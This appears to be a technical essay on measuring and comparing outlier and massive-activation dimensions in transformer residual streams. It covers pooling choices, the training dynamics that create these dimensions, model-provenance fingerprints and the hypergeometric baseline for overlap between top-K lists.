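The mean of A is (2,600 + 511 × 0.2)/512 ≈ 5.3, and nearly all of it comes from one token, so the mean depends heavily on the length of the text. With the same model and 1,024 tokens, A's mean would be about 2.7 and B would rank first. The order changes at about 684 tokens. Joining several short documents into one long sequence has the same effect, because the joined sequence has only one first token.

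The maximum and the root mean square work well for finding massive activations, and the median for finding outlier dimensions. The mean mixes the two in proportions that depend on text length. To cover both, it is better to report two lists, one from the maximum and one from the median, than a single list from an average.

The maximum can only rise or stay the same as tokens are added, so maxima from samples of different sizes are not comparable. Elhage and colleagues, for example, counted the dimensions that exceeded 6 in a batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. One value above 6 among 131,072 was enough for a dimension to count, so adding more sequences could lengthen the list but not shorten it. A mean or median doesn't keep rising with the number of texts.

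A dimension's variance depends on which tokens we compare. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* argues that massive activations contribute little variance because they stay roughly constant across inputs, but in the table, A has by far the larger variance. Both can be true because A varies greatly between the tokens of one text, while its variance would be close to zero if we compared only the first tokens of many texts.

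The order of averaging and taking absolute values also matters. *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture* (2026), a study of image generators, averages the signed values of each dimension and then takes the absolute value. A dimension that alternates between +10 and −10 would score 0 by that method and 10 by the usual one, which takes absolute values first. The signed method therefore finds dimensions with a constant offset, but it can miss a large dimension that changes sign.

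These choices matter less when a dimension is large at all token positions and especially large at a few. *From Attention to Activation* reports that in GPT2-Medium the same dimensions are extreme at all token positions, with the largest values at the first token. Such a dimension would rank high by the mean, the median or the maximum.

### Pooling over layers

The residual stream usually gets larger with depth. If a block adds an update u to a vector x, the new squared length is

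$$\|x+u\|^2=\|x\|^2+\|u\|^2+2\,x\cdot u.$$

Adding an update to the residual vector x makes it longer unless the update points far enough against x. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, note that an update at right angles to x also adds length, and that in high dimensions updates usually don't point against x often enough to prevent growth. In their experiments, standard models reached norms up to 120 times larger than those of models designed to control the norm.

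StefanHex and TurnTrout found that the residual stream norm in GPT2-XL grew by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or nearly fivefold in total. If the norm grew at that rate through all 48 layers, the last 12 would supply 47% of an unweighted average instead of 25%. The norm fell with depth in some of the other models they tested. But where it grows strongly, a list meant to cover the whole model mostly reflects its late layers.

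As an example of how this affects a ranking, suppose a model has 4,096 dimensions and four layers, and the median score across dimensions doubles with each layer (1, 2, 4 and 8). Dimension C is hot in the first three layers, D is hot only in the last, and E is moderately hot in all four. All other dimensions stay close to the median.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores in layers 1 to 4 | 20, 20, 20, 8 | 1, 2, 4, 100 | 4, 8, 16, 32 |
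| Plain average | 17 | **27** | 15 |
| Average after dividing by each layer's median | **9** | 3.9 | 4 |
| Average rank within a layer | about 513 | about 1,536 | **2** |
| Layers at 5 or more times the median | **3** | 1 | 0 |

The plain average puts D first because of a single late layer. Dividing each score by its layer's median puts C first, since a score of 20 is much more unusual in layer 1 than in layer 4. This scaling preserves how far a dimension stands out. The median is a safer divisor than the root mean square, which a single very hot dimension can inflate. With 4,096 dimensions, no score can be more than 64 times the root mean square.

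Ranking within each layer puts E first. Ranks discard the size of the values, so a dimension that comes first at 1,000 times the median scores the same as one that comes first narrowly. One ordinary layer, where C falls to around rank 2,048, also makes its average rank much worse. Using the median rank instead would reduce that effect.

Counting layers is the easiest method to explain, but it needs a threshold, and the choice of threshold can change the ranking. E is at 4 times the median in every layer, so it scores zero with a threshold of 5. A threshold of 3 would give it the highest count of the three dimensions.

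Another option is to rescale each token's vector to the same length before pooling, much as RMSNorm does. This removes the growth with depth, but it also shrinks massive activations. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, no coordinate can then exceed 64, so over 512 tokens the first token could add at most 0.125 to dimension A's mean. Rescaling to correct for depth would therefore also change the ranking of A and B.

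Whatever the method, layers are not independent measurements, because the residual stream carries large values forward. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) found that when the residual connections were removed, large values still emerged in early layers but mostly failed to spread to later ones. In Llama 2 7B, a massive activation is present in the output of 29 of the 32 layers largely because one block put it there, so those layers should not be counted as 29 separate confirmations.

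### Three published measurements

In *LastOPD*, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to imitate larger ones, and their protocol is the closest to the seven steps. They noticed that a few dimensions dominated their measures of similarity between models. To identify these dimensions, they ran 64 texts of 512 tokens through each of five models, averaged each dimension's absolute activation over all layers and tokens, and kept the top 1% of dimensions. The texts were answers a model had written during training. They don't mention scaling by layer.

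| Model | Hidden size | K (top 1%) | Median score | Largest score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 2,048 | 20 | 159.6 | 7,567.0 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2,560 | 25 | 36.4 | 2,079.3 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 40 | 53.6 | 4,448.4 | 83.0 |
| JustRL-1.5B | 1,536 | 15 | 48.0 | 1,532.2 | 31.9 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 1,536 | 15 | 45.6 | 1,818.3 | 39.9 |

The ratios are more useful than the raw scores for comparing models. Qwen3-1.7B-Base has the largest score, but it also has the largest median, and its top dimension stands out less than Qwen3-8B's.

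Yang and colleagues call these dimensions massive activations, but first tokens alone cannot account for most of the size of the top scores. For one token in 512 to produce an average of 7,567, its value would have to be about 3.9 million across all layers. The largest activation that Chen and colleagues found in the much bigger Qwen3-32B was 35,328. The top dimension in Qwen3-1.7B-Base is therefore almost certainly large at many tokens, which makes it an outlier dimension. Because the layers are not scaled, it is also unclear how much of each list comes from the late layers. Neither problem affects the team's main use of the list, which was to find the dimensions that dominated a similarity score computed from unscaled activations. They would matter to someone who wanted to know where in the network a dimension is hot.

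Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, examined the weights of the attention blocks without running any text. Each block has three matrices that read from the residual stream (query, key and value) and one that writes to it (output). Every dimension of the stream corresponds to one column of each reading matrix and one row of the output matrix. The team computed the length of each column and row, and flagged a dimension if the length of its column or row was more than 4 standard deviations above the matrix's average. They called a dimension persistent if they flagged it in at least three layers for the same type of matrix.

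In LLaMA-2-7B, 54 of the 4,096 dimensions are persistent. Dimension 2533, one of the two with massive activations, stands out in the query matrices of all 32 layers, the key matrices of 12 and the output matrices of 13. Dimension 1512 stands out in all 32 output matrices but in only three query matrices and two key matrices, so attention blocks write to it unusually strongly but seldom read from it that way.

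Chance would not produce so many persistent dimensions. If the lengths followed a normal distribution and the layers were independent, a dimension would have a probability of about 0.00003 of exceeding the threshold in a given matrix. The expected number of dimensions flagged in three or more of 32 layers would then be less than one millionth, whereas LLaMA-2-7B has 52 for the key matrices alone. The layers are not independent, since they were all trained to use the same stream. But each layer has its own weights, so repeated flags here are better evidence than repeated large activations, which one block can create and the others pass on.

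The three-layer requirement is stricter for models with fewer layers, since three layers are 9% of the layers in LLaMA-2-7B but 25% of the 12 in BERT-base. Large weights are also only indirect evidence of large activations. *From Attention to Activation* found that the largest weights in its GPT-2 models act on the dimensions with outlier activations, which supports the connection, but a large reading weight could instead compensate for a small normalization gain.

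Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, came across hot dimensions while studying how six models represent negation. They recorded the residual stream at one layer and one token position for 150 sentence pairs that differed only in negation. They then subtracted the average activation for the positive sentences from the average for the negated ones to get a difference vector. They did this in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese, averaged each coordinate's absolute value over the four languages, and compared the largest coordinate with the median.

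The largest score was 525 times the median in Gemma-3-1B, 2,093 times in Gemma-3-4B and 2,198 times in Gemma-3-12B. It was 38 times the median in Llama-3.1-8B, 54 times in Qwen3-4B and 166 times in Qwen3.5-9B. Dividing by the median makes the top scores easier to compare between models and keeps the order of the dimensions within each model.

These rankings measure how much each dimension changes when a sentence is negated, not its raw activation. A dimension can be very hot without changing much. Dimension B from the earlier example has a value of 4 at every token, so its entry in a difference vector would be 4 − 4 = 0.

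Nguyen and colleagues also calculated how much of each vector's squared length came from the top dimension. In Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B, it was between 84% and 93%, depending on the language. In Qwen3.5-9B, it was at most 1.3%, even though its ratio to the median was 166, so many other dimensions must also have been large. A dimension can have a high ratio to the median without being the only large one.

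Different studies sometimes find the same dimensions. Nguyen and colleagues' top dimension in Llama-3.1-8B is 4055, which Dewage and colleagues had flagged in the output matrices of 30 of the 32 layers of LLaMA-3-8B, an earlier release. For BERT-base, Dewage and colleagues list 381 and 308, the same two dimensions that Kovaleva and colleagues found from normalization weights. This agreement is encouraging because the methods have so little in common, but it covers only the most extreme dimensions and provides little evidence about those ranked twentieth or fortieth.

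### Checking a list before comparing it

A top-K list that changes from one sample of texts to the next can't be used to compare models. The simplest check is to split the texts at random into two halves, run all seven steps on each half, and count the dimensions the two lists share. With 64 texts and K = 20, each top-20 list comes from 32 texts, and the count is preferably averaged over many random splits. An average of 19 shared dimensions means the list is stable. If the average is only 12, a low overlap with another model would be hard to interpret, because lists from the same model also differ substantially.

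The split should keep each text whole. Dividing every text down the middle would put all the first tokens in one half, making a list of massive activations seem less reliable than it is. Split-half agreement also tends to understate the reliability of the full list, because each half has only half the data. It cannot detect errors that affect both halves, such as forgetting to remove the padding.

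Both halves also come from the same corpus, so a second check is to repeat the measurement on different text. Yang and colleagues used answers to mathematics problems, while Macocco and colleagues used Wikipedia. Massive activations should change very little between corpora. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that once a massive activation has emerged, the vector of the token carrying it stays nearly the same across tasks and inputs. Outlier dimensions could be more sensitive to the choice of text. In the last layer of pythia-12b, Macocco and colleagues found that the values of many outlier dimensions rise or fall with the frequency of the word the model predicts. Program code has a different mix of common tokens, so measuring on it might produce a somewhat different order.

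The third check is to vary K. There is rarely a strong reason to prefer 20 to 15 or 30, so a result that holds only at K = 20 is suspect. Geneticists face the same problem when they compare lists of top-ranked genes. *Overlapping Probabilities of Top Ranking Gene Lists* (2006) plots the significance of the overlap against the length of the list for three pairs of autoimmune diseases. A similar curve for hot dimensions would show whether a result depends on one choice of K. Anyone who reports a single K should choose it before looking at the overlap, since the choice affects the p-value.

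K can be a fixed number or a fixed share of the hidden size. The top 1% contains 15 dimensions in JustRL-1.5B and 40 in Qwen3-8B. A fixed K of 20 would be simpler to compare across models, but it would cover 1.3% of the dimensions in the smaller model and 0.5% in the larger one.

Finally, the scores can show whether the cut-off is sensible. In LLaMA2-13B, the third-largest activation is far smaller than the first two, so a list of two dimensions ends at a clear gap. A list of 20 would add 18 dimensions whose scores are probably much closer together, and small differences between samples could decide which ones make the list. For example, if the 20th and 21st dimensions had true scores of 5.0 and 4.9, each measured with an independent standard error of 0.2, a new sample would reverse their order about 36% of the time.

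A top-K list can be stable even when no clear gap separates its scores from the rest. With enough text, the standard errors become so small that even closely spaced scores keep their order, and the two halves can agree on all 20 dimensions although most score barely above their neighbours. Only the dimensions above the gap are clearly hot, so it is worth publishing the scores along with the indices, or at least the ratio between the last score on the list and the first one left off. Yang and colleagues give the largest and the median score for each model, which shows that the top dimension stands out but not whether the 15th or 40th does.

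## When the same dimension number can be hot in two models

If dimension 1415 is on two models' top-K lists, the models may be related, or the match may be a coincidence. The optimizer seems to be why large values collect in single dimensions, but which dimensions they collect in depends on the model's random initialization. An index therefore means the same thing in two models only if something makes their coordinates correspond.

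### How a dimension becomes hot

In 2023, Elhage and colleagues looked for the cause by elimination. They had ruled out LayerNorm through their results with simplified normalization, and another possible cause was rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so adding a small number to a very large one loses detail. A model might therefore benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates.

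To test this, the team trained two models with fixed random rotations built in. In the first, the same rotation sat between the residual stream and every block, so the blocks computed in one set of coordinates and communicated in another. In the second, every point where a block reads or writes had its own rotation. Both models performed about as well as the original, which is evidence against the idea that limited precision makes the ordinary coordinates valuable. The kurtosis of both residual streams was almost exactly 3, the value for coordinates with no special role. In the coordinates where the blocks computed, however, heavy tails reappeared in the model with the shared rotation, while only small tails remained in the model with separate rotations.

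The outliers therefore followed the coordinates of the weight matrices, and became large only when all the layers used the same coordinates. This led Elhage and colleagues to suspect Adam, though they did not claim to have proved it. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of the squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Each weight thus has its own step size, and rotating the coordinates would change the steps.

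Training runs with other optimizers have since made the case much stronger. A 12-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories with Adam reached an excess kurtosis above 100. When the same model was trained with stochastic gradient descent, which applies one step size to all weights, its excess kurtosis stayed at about 0. This second run took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so a lack of training cannot explain the missing outliers. That is only one small model, but *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) cites a larger example. In 2025, Park and colleagues replaced Adam with an optimizer meant to avoid special coordinates and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens without the usual outliers.

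McClendon and colleagues also measured how Adam keeps large dimensions large. A dimension's size depends on the weights that write to it. The gradient pushes those weights to grow, while weight decay shrinks them. In Pythia-410m, the raw gradient's push on the largest dimensions had a fractional rate of about 0.0001, far too weak to balance a decay rate of 0.01. After Adam rescaled the gradient, the push on these dimensions exceeded the decay rate, while the push on randomly chosen dimensions stayed near zero.

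### When training settles the index

The largest dimensions emerge early in training. McClendon and colleagues followed Pythia-410m through its public checkpoints and found that the three dimensions with the largest values at the end of training had held the top three ranks since about step 4,000 of 143,000. In a 51-million-parameter model that the team trained itself, the largest dimension changed from 221 to 308 and then to 207, which remained the largest from about step 5,000 of 40,000.

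The dimensions below the top three take longer to settle. In Pythia-410m, the fourth-ranked dimension kept its rank at first but later collapsed, and other middling dimensions shrank at different times. Between steps 16,000 and 143,000, the top three grew from 55% to 99% of the squared length of the vector containing them. A top-20 list from a partly trained model could therefore change a lot by the end of training, even if its first three entries stay the same.

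No one yet knows why some of these dimensions survive and others collapse. The push from Adam was similar for both groups, and McClendon and colleagues tested several other explanations, but none worked. Nothing in their results suggests that particular dimension numbers are favoured, which matters more for comparing indices.

Where massive activations form doesn't make particular dimension numbers more likely to be hot either. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports that they form in one layer, layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. The normalization before that layer's feed-forward block enlarges the first token's vector far more than the others, and the block amplifies it further. The block's output weights must then largely determine which dimensions receive the large values, and those weights start as random numbers.

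Changes in architecture can move the outliers without removing them. In Vemula's experiment with a separate, protected stream for the answer, dimension 22 dominated both streams. The map that copies one stream into the other starts out as the identity, so dimension 22 initially feeds dimension 22, which partly explains the match. With a stronger penalty on writing to the protected stream, dimension 22 was the top dimension in 96% of layers instead of 58%.

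### Why an index has no common meaning

Adam treats all the coordinate axes alike but treats them differently from other directions, so renumbering the coordinates only reorders the entries of its step, while rotating them can change the step itself. Suppose two weights have gradients of 3 and −0.1. Adam's first step divides each gradient by its own magnitude, so the step is proportional to (1, −1). If we swap the weights, the gradients become (−0.1, 3) and the step becomes (−1, 1), which is the same step with the weights swapped. If we instead rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, let Adam take its step there and rotate back, the step is proportional to (1, 0).

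We can turn this into an argument about whole training runs. Write θ for all the weights of a model and πθ for the same weights after renumbering the dimensions of the residual stream. The renumbering reorders the columns of the embedding table, the rows of every matrix that reads from the stream, the columns of every matrix that writes to it, and the normalization gains. The argument has four steps:

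1. The two models compute the same function, so they have the same loss on any text: $\mathcal L(\pi\theta)=\mathcal L(\theta)$.
2. Their gradients are therefore the same numbers in a different order: $\nabla\mathcal L(\pi\theta)=\pi\nabla\mathcal L(\theta)$.
3. Adam applies the same formula to every weight separately, and so does weight decay. If one run starts from $\theta_0$ and another from $\pi\theta_0$, and both see the same texts in the same order, they end at $\theta_T$ and $\pi\theta_T$.
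4. Standard initialization draws all the weights of a matrix independently from one distribution, so $\theta_0$ and $\pi\theta_0$ are equally likely starting points. The outcomes $\theta_T$ and $\pi\theta_T$ are then equally likely too.

Let S be the set of K hot dimensions in the finished model. Since some renumbering turns any set of K indices into any other, all such sets must be equally likely:

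$$\Pr(S=A)=\frac{1}{\binom{d}{K}}\quad\text{for every set } A \text{ of } K \text{ indices.}$$

The lists of hot dimensions from two models with equal hidden sizes and independent random initializations should therefore overlap at chance level. This holds even if both models are trained on the same data in the same order, because the argument doesn't depend on the data. If the data lead both models to develop a large value at the start of every text, for example, the number of the dimension that holds it will be random in each model.

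The argument holds only up to rounding error, because computers can get slightly different results when they add the same numbers in a different order. There is no obvious reason for these errors to favour the same index in two models. The argument also applies only to lists made by a rule that ignores the index. A program that breaks ties by choosing the lower index, for example, could produce matches among dimensions with equal scores.

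### Testing the argument on repeated training runs

The most direct test is to train the same model again from a different seed. The seed is the number that starts the random number generator, so changing it changes the starting weights. McClendon and colleagues recorded the three largest dimensions at the token with the massive activation.

| Model | Hidden size | Seed | Three largest dimensions |
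|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | 1,024 | Default | 357, 130, 966 |
| Pythia-410m | 1,024 | 1 | 110, 345, 27 |
| Pythia-410m | 1,024 | 2 | 424, 584, 216 |
| 51 million parameters | 512 | 1337 | 207, 399, 308 |
| 51 million parameters | 512 | 2024 | 263, 114, 399 |

The three Pythia runs have no hot dimension in common. The two smaller models share dimension 399, an overlap that chance would produce in a little under 2% of such pairs. That is unusual, but the table contains four comparisons between runs of the same model, and dimension 399 is not the hottest in either run. It would take more seeds to tell whether the overlap is due to anything besides chance.

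These results show that neither the architecture nor the data fixes the index of the largest dimension. They cannot rule out a slight preference for some indices, because lists of three from 1,024 dimensions would rarely overlap even with such a preference. They also don't cover dimensions ranked below the top three. Each run had the same top three dimensions on ten unrelated passages of text, so noisy measurement does not explain the differences between seeds.

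Released models fit the same pattern. LLaMA2-7B and Mixtral-8x7B both have a hidden size of 4,096, but their massive activations have no dimension in common.

### What can tie two models' numbering together

The symmetry argument fails if the starting weights, or anything else in training, set the same indices apart in both models. The most common cause is inherited weights. Fine-tuning, further pretraining and reinforcement learning all start from an existing model, so dimension 1415 of the new model begins as dimension 1415 of the old one. Merging descendants of one model, usually by averaging their weights, also preserves the numbering. Because the largest dimensions settle so early, even two runs that split after the first few per cent of training would probably share them.

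A shared initialization seed can have a similar effect. Two teams that use the same code, the same layer sizes and a popular seed such as 42 may start from identical weights without knowing it. A shared seed could also explain why Vemula's two models with a protected stream, which differed only in the strength of a penalty, both had dimension 22 as their leading outlier. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because Vemula trained one seed per configuration and does not report whether the two configurations used the same one.

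But the starting weights do not fully determine which dimension becomes hottest. In the 51-million-parameter model, two other dimensions were hottest before dimension 207 was, and different data might have produced a different result. A shared seed is therefore a reason to expect more overlap than chance, but not necessarily as much as between a model and its fine-tuned version.

Teams sometimes copy another model's embedding table into a new model and initialize the other weights randomly. Dimension numbers then correspond across the two models because each token begins with the same value in each dimension. It is less clear how strongly this affects the hot dimensions. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2026) compared untrained models that shared an embedding table but had different random weights in their blocks. The models still had very different biases. In one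 1.2-billion-parameter architecture, the most frequent prediction was token 23062 with seed 42 and token 20694 with seed 43. These results concern predictions rather than hot dimensions, but they suggest that the blocks can matter more than the shared table.

Fixed position vectors also give indices a common meaning. The original transformer of 2017 added a vector of sines and cosines to each token's embedding to mark its position. For a pair of dimensions numbered 2i and 2i + 1, the values at position p are

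$$\sin\left(p/10000^{2i/d}\right)\quad\text{and}\quad\cos\left(p/10000^{2i/d}\right).$$

Sinusoidal position encoding adds 0 to every even dimension and 1 to every odd one at position 0. The values added to low-numbered dimensions change quickly from token to token, while those added to the highest-numbered dimensions hardly change over hundreds of tokens. All models that use this encoding share the pattern, so their hot dimensions could overlap more than expected by chance even if the models share no weights. This does not affect most current language models, which encode position by rotating vectors inside the attention blocks. Position vectors learned from a random start, as in GPT-2, also do not favor particular dimension numbers.

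Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", can also link the two models' hot dimensions. If the student starts from random weights and learns only from the teacher's predictions, the symmetry argument still applies. But if training also compares the two models' hidden vectors coordinate by coordinate, it pushes the student to put its large values in the teacher's dimensions. The method of Yang and colleagues can do this when the two models have the same width, because the adapter between them is then the identity.

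Dimension numbers do not correspond between models with different hidden sizes. Qwen3-4B has 2,560 dimensions and Qwen3-8B has 4,096, so dimension 3000 exists only in Qwen3-8B, and dimension 1000 of one has no counterpart in the other. Using the same seed would not make them correspond, because the random numbers would fill matrices of different shapes. The one exception is a narrower model made by deleting dimensions from a wider one. Its indices should not be compared directly with the wider model's, but they can be translated back if someone kept a record of the deletions.

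### How well hot dimensions survive further training

In 2023, Rudman and colleagues found early evidence that fine-tuned models inherit outlier dimensions. They fine-tuned eight small models, varying the task and the seed. GPT-2's top three outlier dimensions were the same before and after fine-tuning. GPT-2 and RoBERTa both had dimensions that met the variance rule in all 20 fine-tuned versions. Outlier dimensions persisted less consistently in the Pythia models, and in Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, no dimension qualified in more than 70% of versions.

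The seeds in this experiment affected only fine-tuning, so all 20 versions of a model began with the same pretrained weights. The finding that outliers persist "regardless of" the seed therefore doesn't contradict McClendon and colleagues, who found different outlier dimensions when they changed the seed for all of training.

Rudman and colleagues also found that the four most common outlier dimensions in BERT were the same as those in DistilBERT, a smaller model distilled from it. They took this as a sign that outliers persist through distillation. But DistilBERT's developers initialized it with every second layer of BERT and trained it partly to align its hidden vectors with BERT's. Either choice could explain the match, so it doesn't show that learning from another model's predictions is enough to transfer the indices.

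Massive activations can stay in the same dimensions even when a model learns to handle a new kind of input. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined models that combine a language model with an image encoder, which turns a picture into vectors that the language model processes like tokens. LLaVA-1.5-7B has its massive activations in dimensions 1415 and 2533, as does LLaMA-2, the model it builds on. Some of the image tokens have them too, often in parts of the picture with little relevance to the question. The team counted a token as one of these if the larger of its two values, divided by the root mean square of the whole vector, was at least 20, where the maximum possible is 64.

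Yang and colleagues compared the top 1% of dimensions in JustRL-1.5B and R1-Distill-1.5B, two models of the same lineage with a hidden size of 1,536. They found that the models share 93% of these dimensions, or 14 of the 15 in each list. If the lists were chosen at random, the probability of an overlap this large would be about 5 × 10⁻³². This suggests that inheritance extends well beyond the one or two most extreme dimensions.

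This evidence still comes from a single pair of models. The other three models in the study all have different widths, so there is no unrelated pair of the same width for comparison. We also can't infer from one pair how quickly the overlap would decline with more training or a change of subject. An ideal study would take many descendants of one model and many independent models of the same width, and plot overlap against K for both groups.

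### Fingerprints of origin

Tools that trace where a model came from rely on the same inheritance. They are needed because many models have no documented parent. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an estimate that this is true of more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models.

One signal in their tool is the cosine similarity between weights at identical positions in two models. A compressed copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its parent, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. We would expect the second score from the symmetry argument, since the same position has no common meaning in unrelated models.

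Unrelated models can score much higher on measures that ignore individual positions. The tool also compares how the spread of the attention weights varies from layer to layer, and unrelated models typically have correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 on this measure. In 2025, an anonymous group used a correlation of 0.927 to argue that Huawei's Pangu Pro derived from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, which Huawei denied. Readers need the range for unrelated models to judge how unusual that correlation is, and they need the same kind of baseline to interpret an overlap count.

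Another test, from *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026), distinguishes models that inherited another model's weights from those that only learned to imitate it. It multiplies the input and output weights of each block to obtain a d × d matrix, subtracts the part proportional to the identity, which independently trained models have in common, and measures the cosine similarity of what remains. In the paper's experiments, fine-tuned, pruned and compressed descendants all scored higher than independent models and students distilled from scratch. The score also correctly sorted ten public models with the LLaMA-2 architecture into three descendants and seven unrelated models.

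Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SeedPrints* that recognizing fine-tuned models is relatively easy, and that a stricter test should identify a model's random initialization. The method relies on a bias that exists before training. When Li and colleagues fed random sequences to untrained transformers, some dimensions of the last layer had the highest value far more often than others, and which ones did depended on the seed.

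SeedPrints begins much like a comparison of top-K lists:

1. Feed the same random vectors to both models and average each dimension of the last hidden layer.
2. List the m dimensions with the highest averages in each model, and keep those on both lists.
3. For each shared dimension, calculate the rank correlation between the two models' values across the inputs.
4. Test whether these correlations are higher than those from two tables of unrelated random numbers, with a threshold of p < 0.01.

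The ranking uses signed averages, so the lists would leave out hot dimensions with large negative values. The overlap determines which dimensions to examine, but the verdict depends on whether their values rise and fall together, not on the size of the overlap.

Li and colleagues trained four small models from different seeds on the same texts in the same order. Each trained model matched its own starting weights, with p-values between 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 0.0006. When they compared starting weights with a model trained from a different seed, the p-values were between 0.035 and 0.43. As the symmetry argument predicts, training on the same data did not make the models' fingerprints converge.

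The trace fades with training but can last a long time. For a version of LLaMA-2-7B fine-tuned on 5 million tokens, the p-value was about 10⁻⁴¹. For Code Llama, which had 500 billion tokens of further training, it was 0.002. In a separate experiment, the correlations between a model and its own starting weights were small and overlapped with those for a different seed, so only a test across many dimensions can detect the difference reliably. A short list of hot dimensions probably won't identify a seed as well as SeedPrints does.

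### Common origin and common features

If two models have equal width and no fixed position vectors, an index overlap far above chance is strong evidence of common origin. The origin could be inherited weights, a shared seed or a copied component, but the overlap alone can't show which of these it was or which model came first.

A low overlap is weaker evidence of independence, because anyone can renumber a model's dimensions without changing its behaviour. Sweeney's relabelling experiment reduced a top-10 overlap to zero this way. Thakur and Khoury's score withstands renumbering inside a block, but renumbering the residual stream should disrupt the score too, because each entry of their matrices belongs to a pair of stream dimensions. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) describes a fingerprint designed to be unaffected by such renumbering.

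Index overlap does not show whether two models independently developed the same feature. If they did, the feature would most likely have a different index in each model and would not appear in the overlap. Two related models can also share an index because both inherited it from a common ancestor.

General similarity measures do not settle this question either. Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the pattern of similarities among tokens in two models, so it works for models of different widths. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* reports that CKA can greatly overestimate similarity when there are many dimensions and few samples, and that unrelated models can score highly. Hot dimensions can also inflate CKA. Yang and colleagues found a CKA of 0.99 between the middle layers of Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B, although the models scored 24.5 and 82.9 on a mathematics test.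 A few hot dimensions caused much of the apparent agreement.

To find out whether two models have a similar dimension, we can ignore the indices and match dimensions by their activations. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, did this for the neurons of GPT-2 models trained from five different seeds. They ran 100 million tokens of the same text through each model and calculated the correlation between every neuron in one model and every neuron in the others. For neuron i of model A and neuron j of model B, this is

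$$\rho_{ij}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_t(a_{t,i},\,b_{t,j})}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j},$$

where $a_{t,i}$ and $b_{t,j}$ are their activations at token t, and $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ are their standard deviations. The best match for neuron i is the j with the highest correlation.

With thousands of candidates, the best match can look good even if all of them are poor. The team therefore repeated the search after mixing the neurons in each layer of model B using a random matrix that is approximately a rotation. They subtracted the best correlation in the mixed version from the best one in the original, and averaged the difference over the other four models. A neuron counted as universal if the result exceeded 0.5, a threshold that Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge is arbitrary. In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed, compared with 4.2% in GPT2-small.

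These were neurons inside the feed-forward blocks, so the percentages do not measure how many hot dimensions have counterparts. The method also works for hot dimensions, with a few changes. Since a residual stream dimension can have the opposite sign in another model, the search should use the absolute value of the correlation. It can include models of different widths, because it compares activations rather than indices. The two models must process the same tokens, or the analysis must align their activations by position in the text.

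Massive activations need separate treatment. If two dimensions both have values in the thousands at the first token and near zero elsewhere, their correlation will be close to 1 however the small values vary. The random rotation does not correct for this, because even when it spreads a massive activation over thousands of coordinates, most of the resulting values are still far larger than a typical value. Most of the rotated coordinates will also correlate strongly with the first dimension, so subtracting the baseline will hide the match. One solution is to leave out the tokens with massive activations when calculating correlations and check separately whether the two models have their massive activations at the same tokens.

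## The hypergeometric baseline, derived and applied

If two models have the same hidden size and started training from independent random weights, every set of K dimensions is equally likely to be the second model's top-K list. The number of indices the two models' lists share by chance therefore follows the hypergeometric distribution, which we can derive by counting.

### Counting the possible lists

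The first model's list, A, contains K of the d dimensions, and the second model's list, B, contains n. K and n are equal in most comparisons, but the derivation doesn't require it.

Hold A fixed. B could then be any set of n dimensions, and there are $\binom{d}{n}$ of those, where $\binom{d}{n}$ is the number of ways to choose n things out of d when order doesn't matter. To build a list that shares exactly x dimensions with A, we choose x of the K dimensions on A and fill the other n − x places from the d − K dimensions that are not on A. The first choice has $\binom{K}{x}$ possibilities and the second has $\binom{d-K}{n-x}$. If all versions of B are equally likely, the probability of an overlap of x is the number of lists with that overlap divided by the number of all lists:

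$$P(X=x)=\frac{\binom{K}{x}\binom{d-K}{n-x}}{\binom{d}{n}}.$$

Suppose there are 10 dimensions, and lists A and B each contain 3 of them. Of the 120 possible choices for B, 35 share no dimensions with A, 63 share one, 21 share two and 1 shares all three. When each list covers 30% of the dimensions, as here, two unrelated lists share at least one dimension 71% of the time.

Only B has to be random, so A can be any list, including one chosen by studying the first model. Swapping K and n leaves the probabilities unchanged, so we can hold either model's list fixed.

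The p-value for an observed overlap x is the probability of sharing at least that many dimensions:

$$P(X\ge x)=\sum_{i=x}^{\min(K,n)}\frac{\binom{K}{i}\binom{d-K}{n-i}}{\binom{d}{n}}.$$

### Mean and variance

The mean needs no binomial coefficients. Each dimension on A has a probability of n/d of also being on B, and A has K dimensions, so the expected overlap is

$$E[X]=\frac{nK}{d}.$$

Expected values add even though the K events are not independent. *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025) uses the same argument to calculate the expected overlap between two random selections of experts, the alternative feed-forward blocks to which such a model routes each token. If each selection contains k of the N experts, the expected overlap is k²/N, so doubling the size of both selections quadruples it.

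Some papers report the overlap as a share of the list, so the baseline is n/d. *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026) ranks the channels of Qwen2.5 models by how much their activations differ between two versions of a model, and again by how much their weights differ. It then compares the overlap between the top 1% of each ranking with a random baseline of 1%. The overlap was always above the baseline, reaching 20% to 25% in a few cases and staying below 10% in others.

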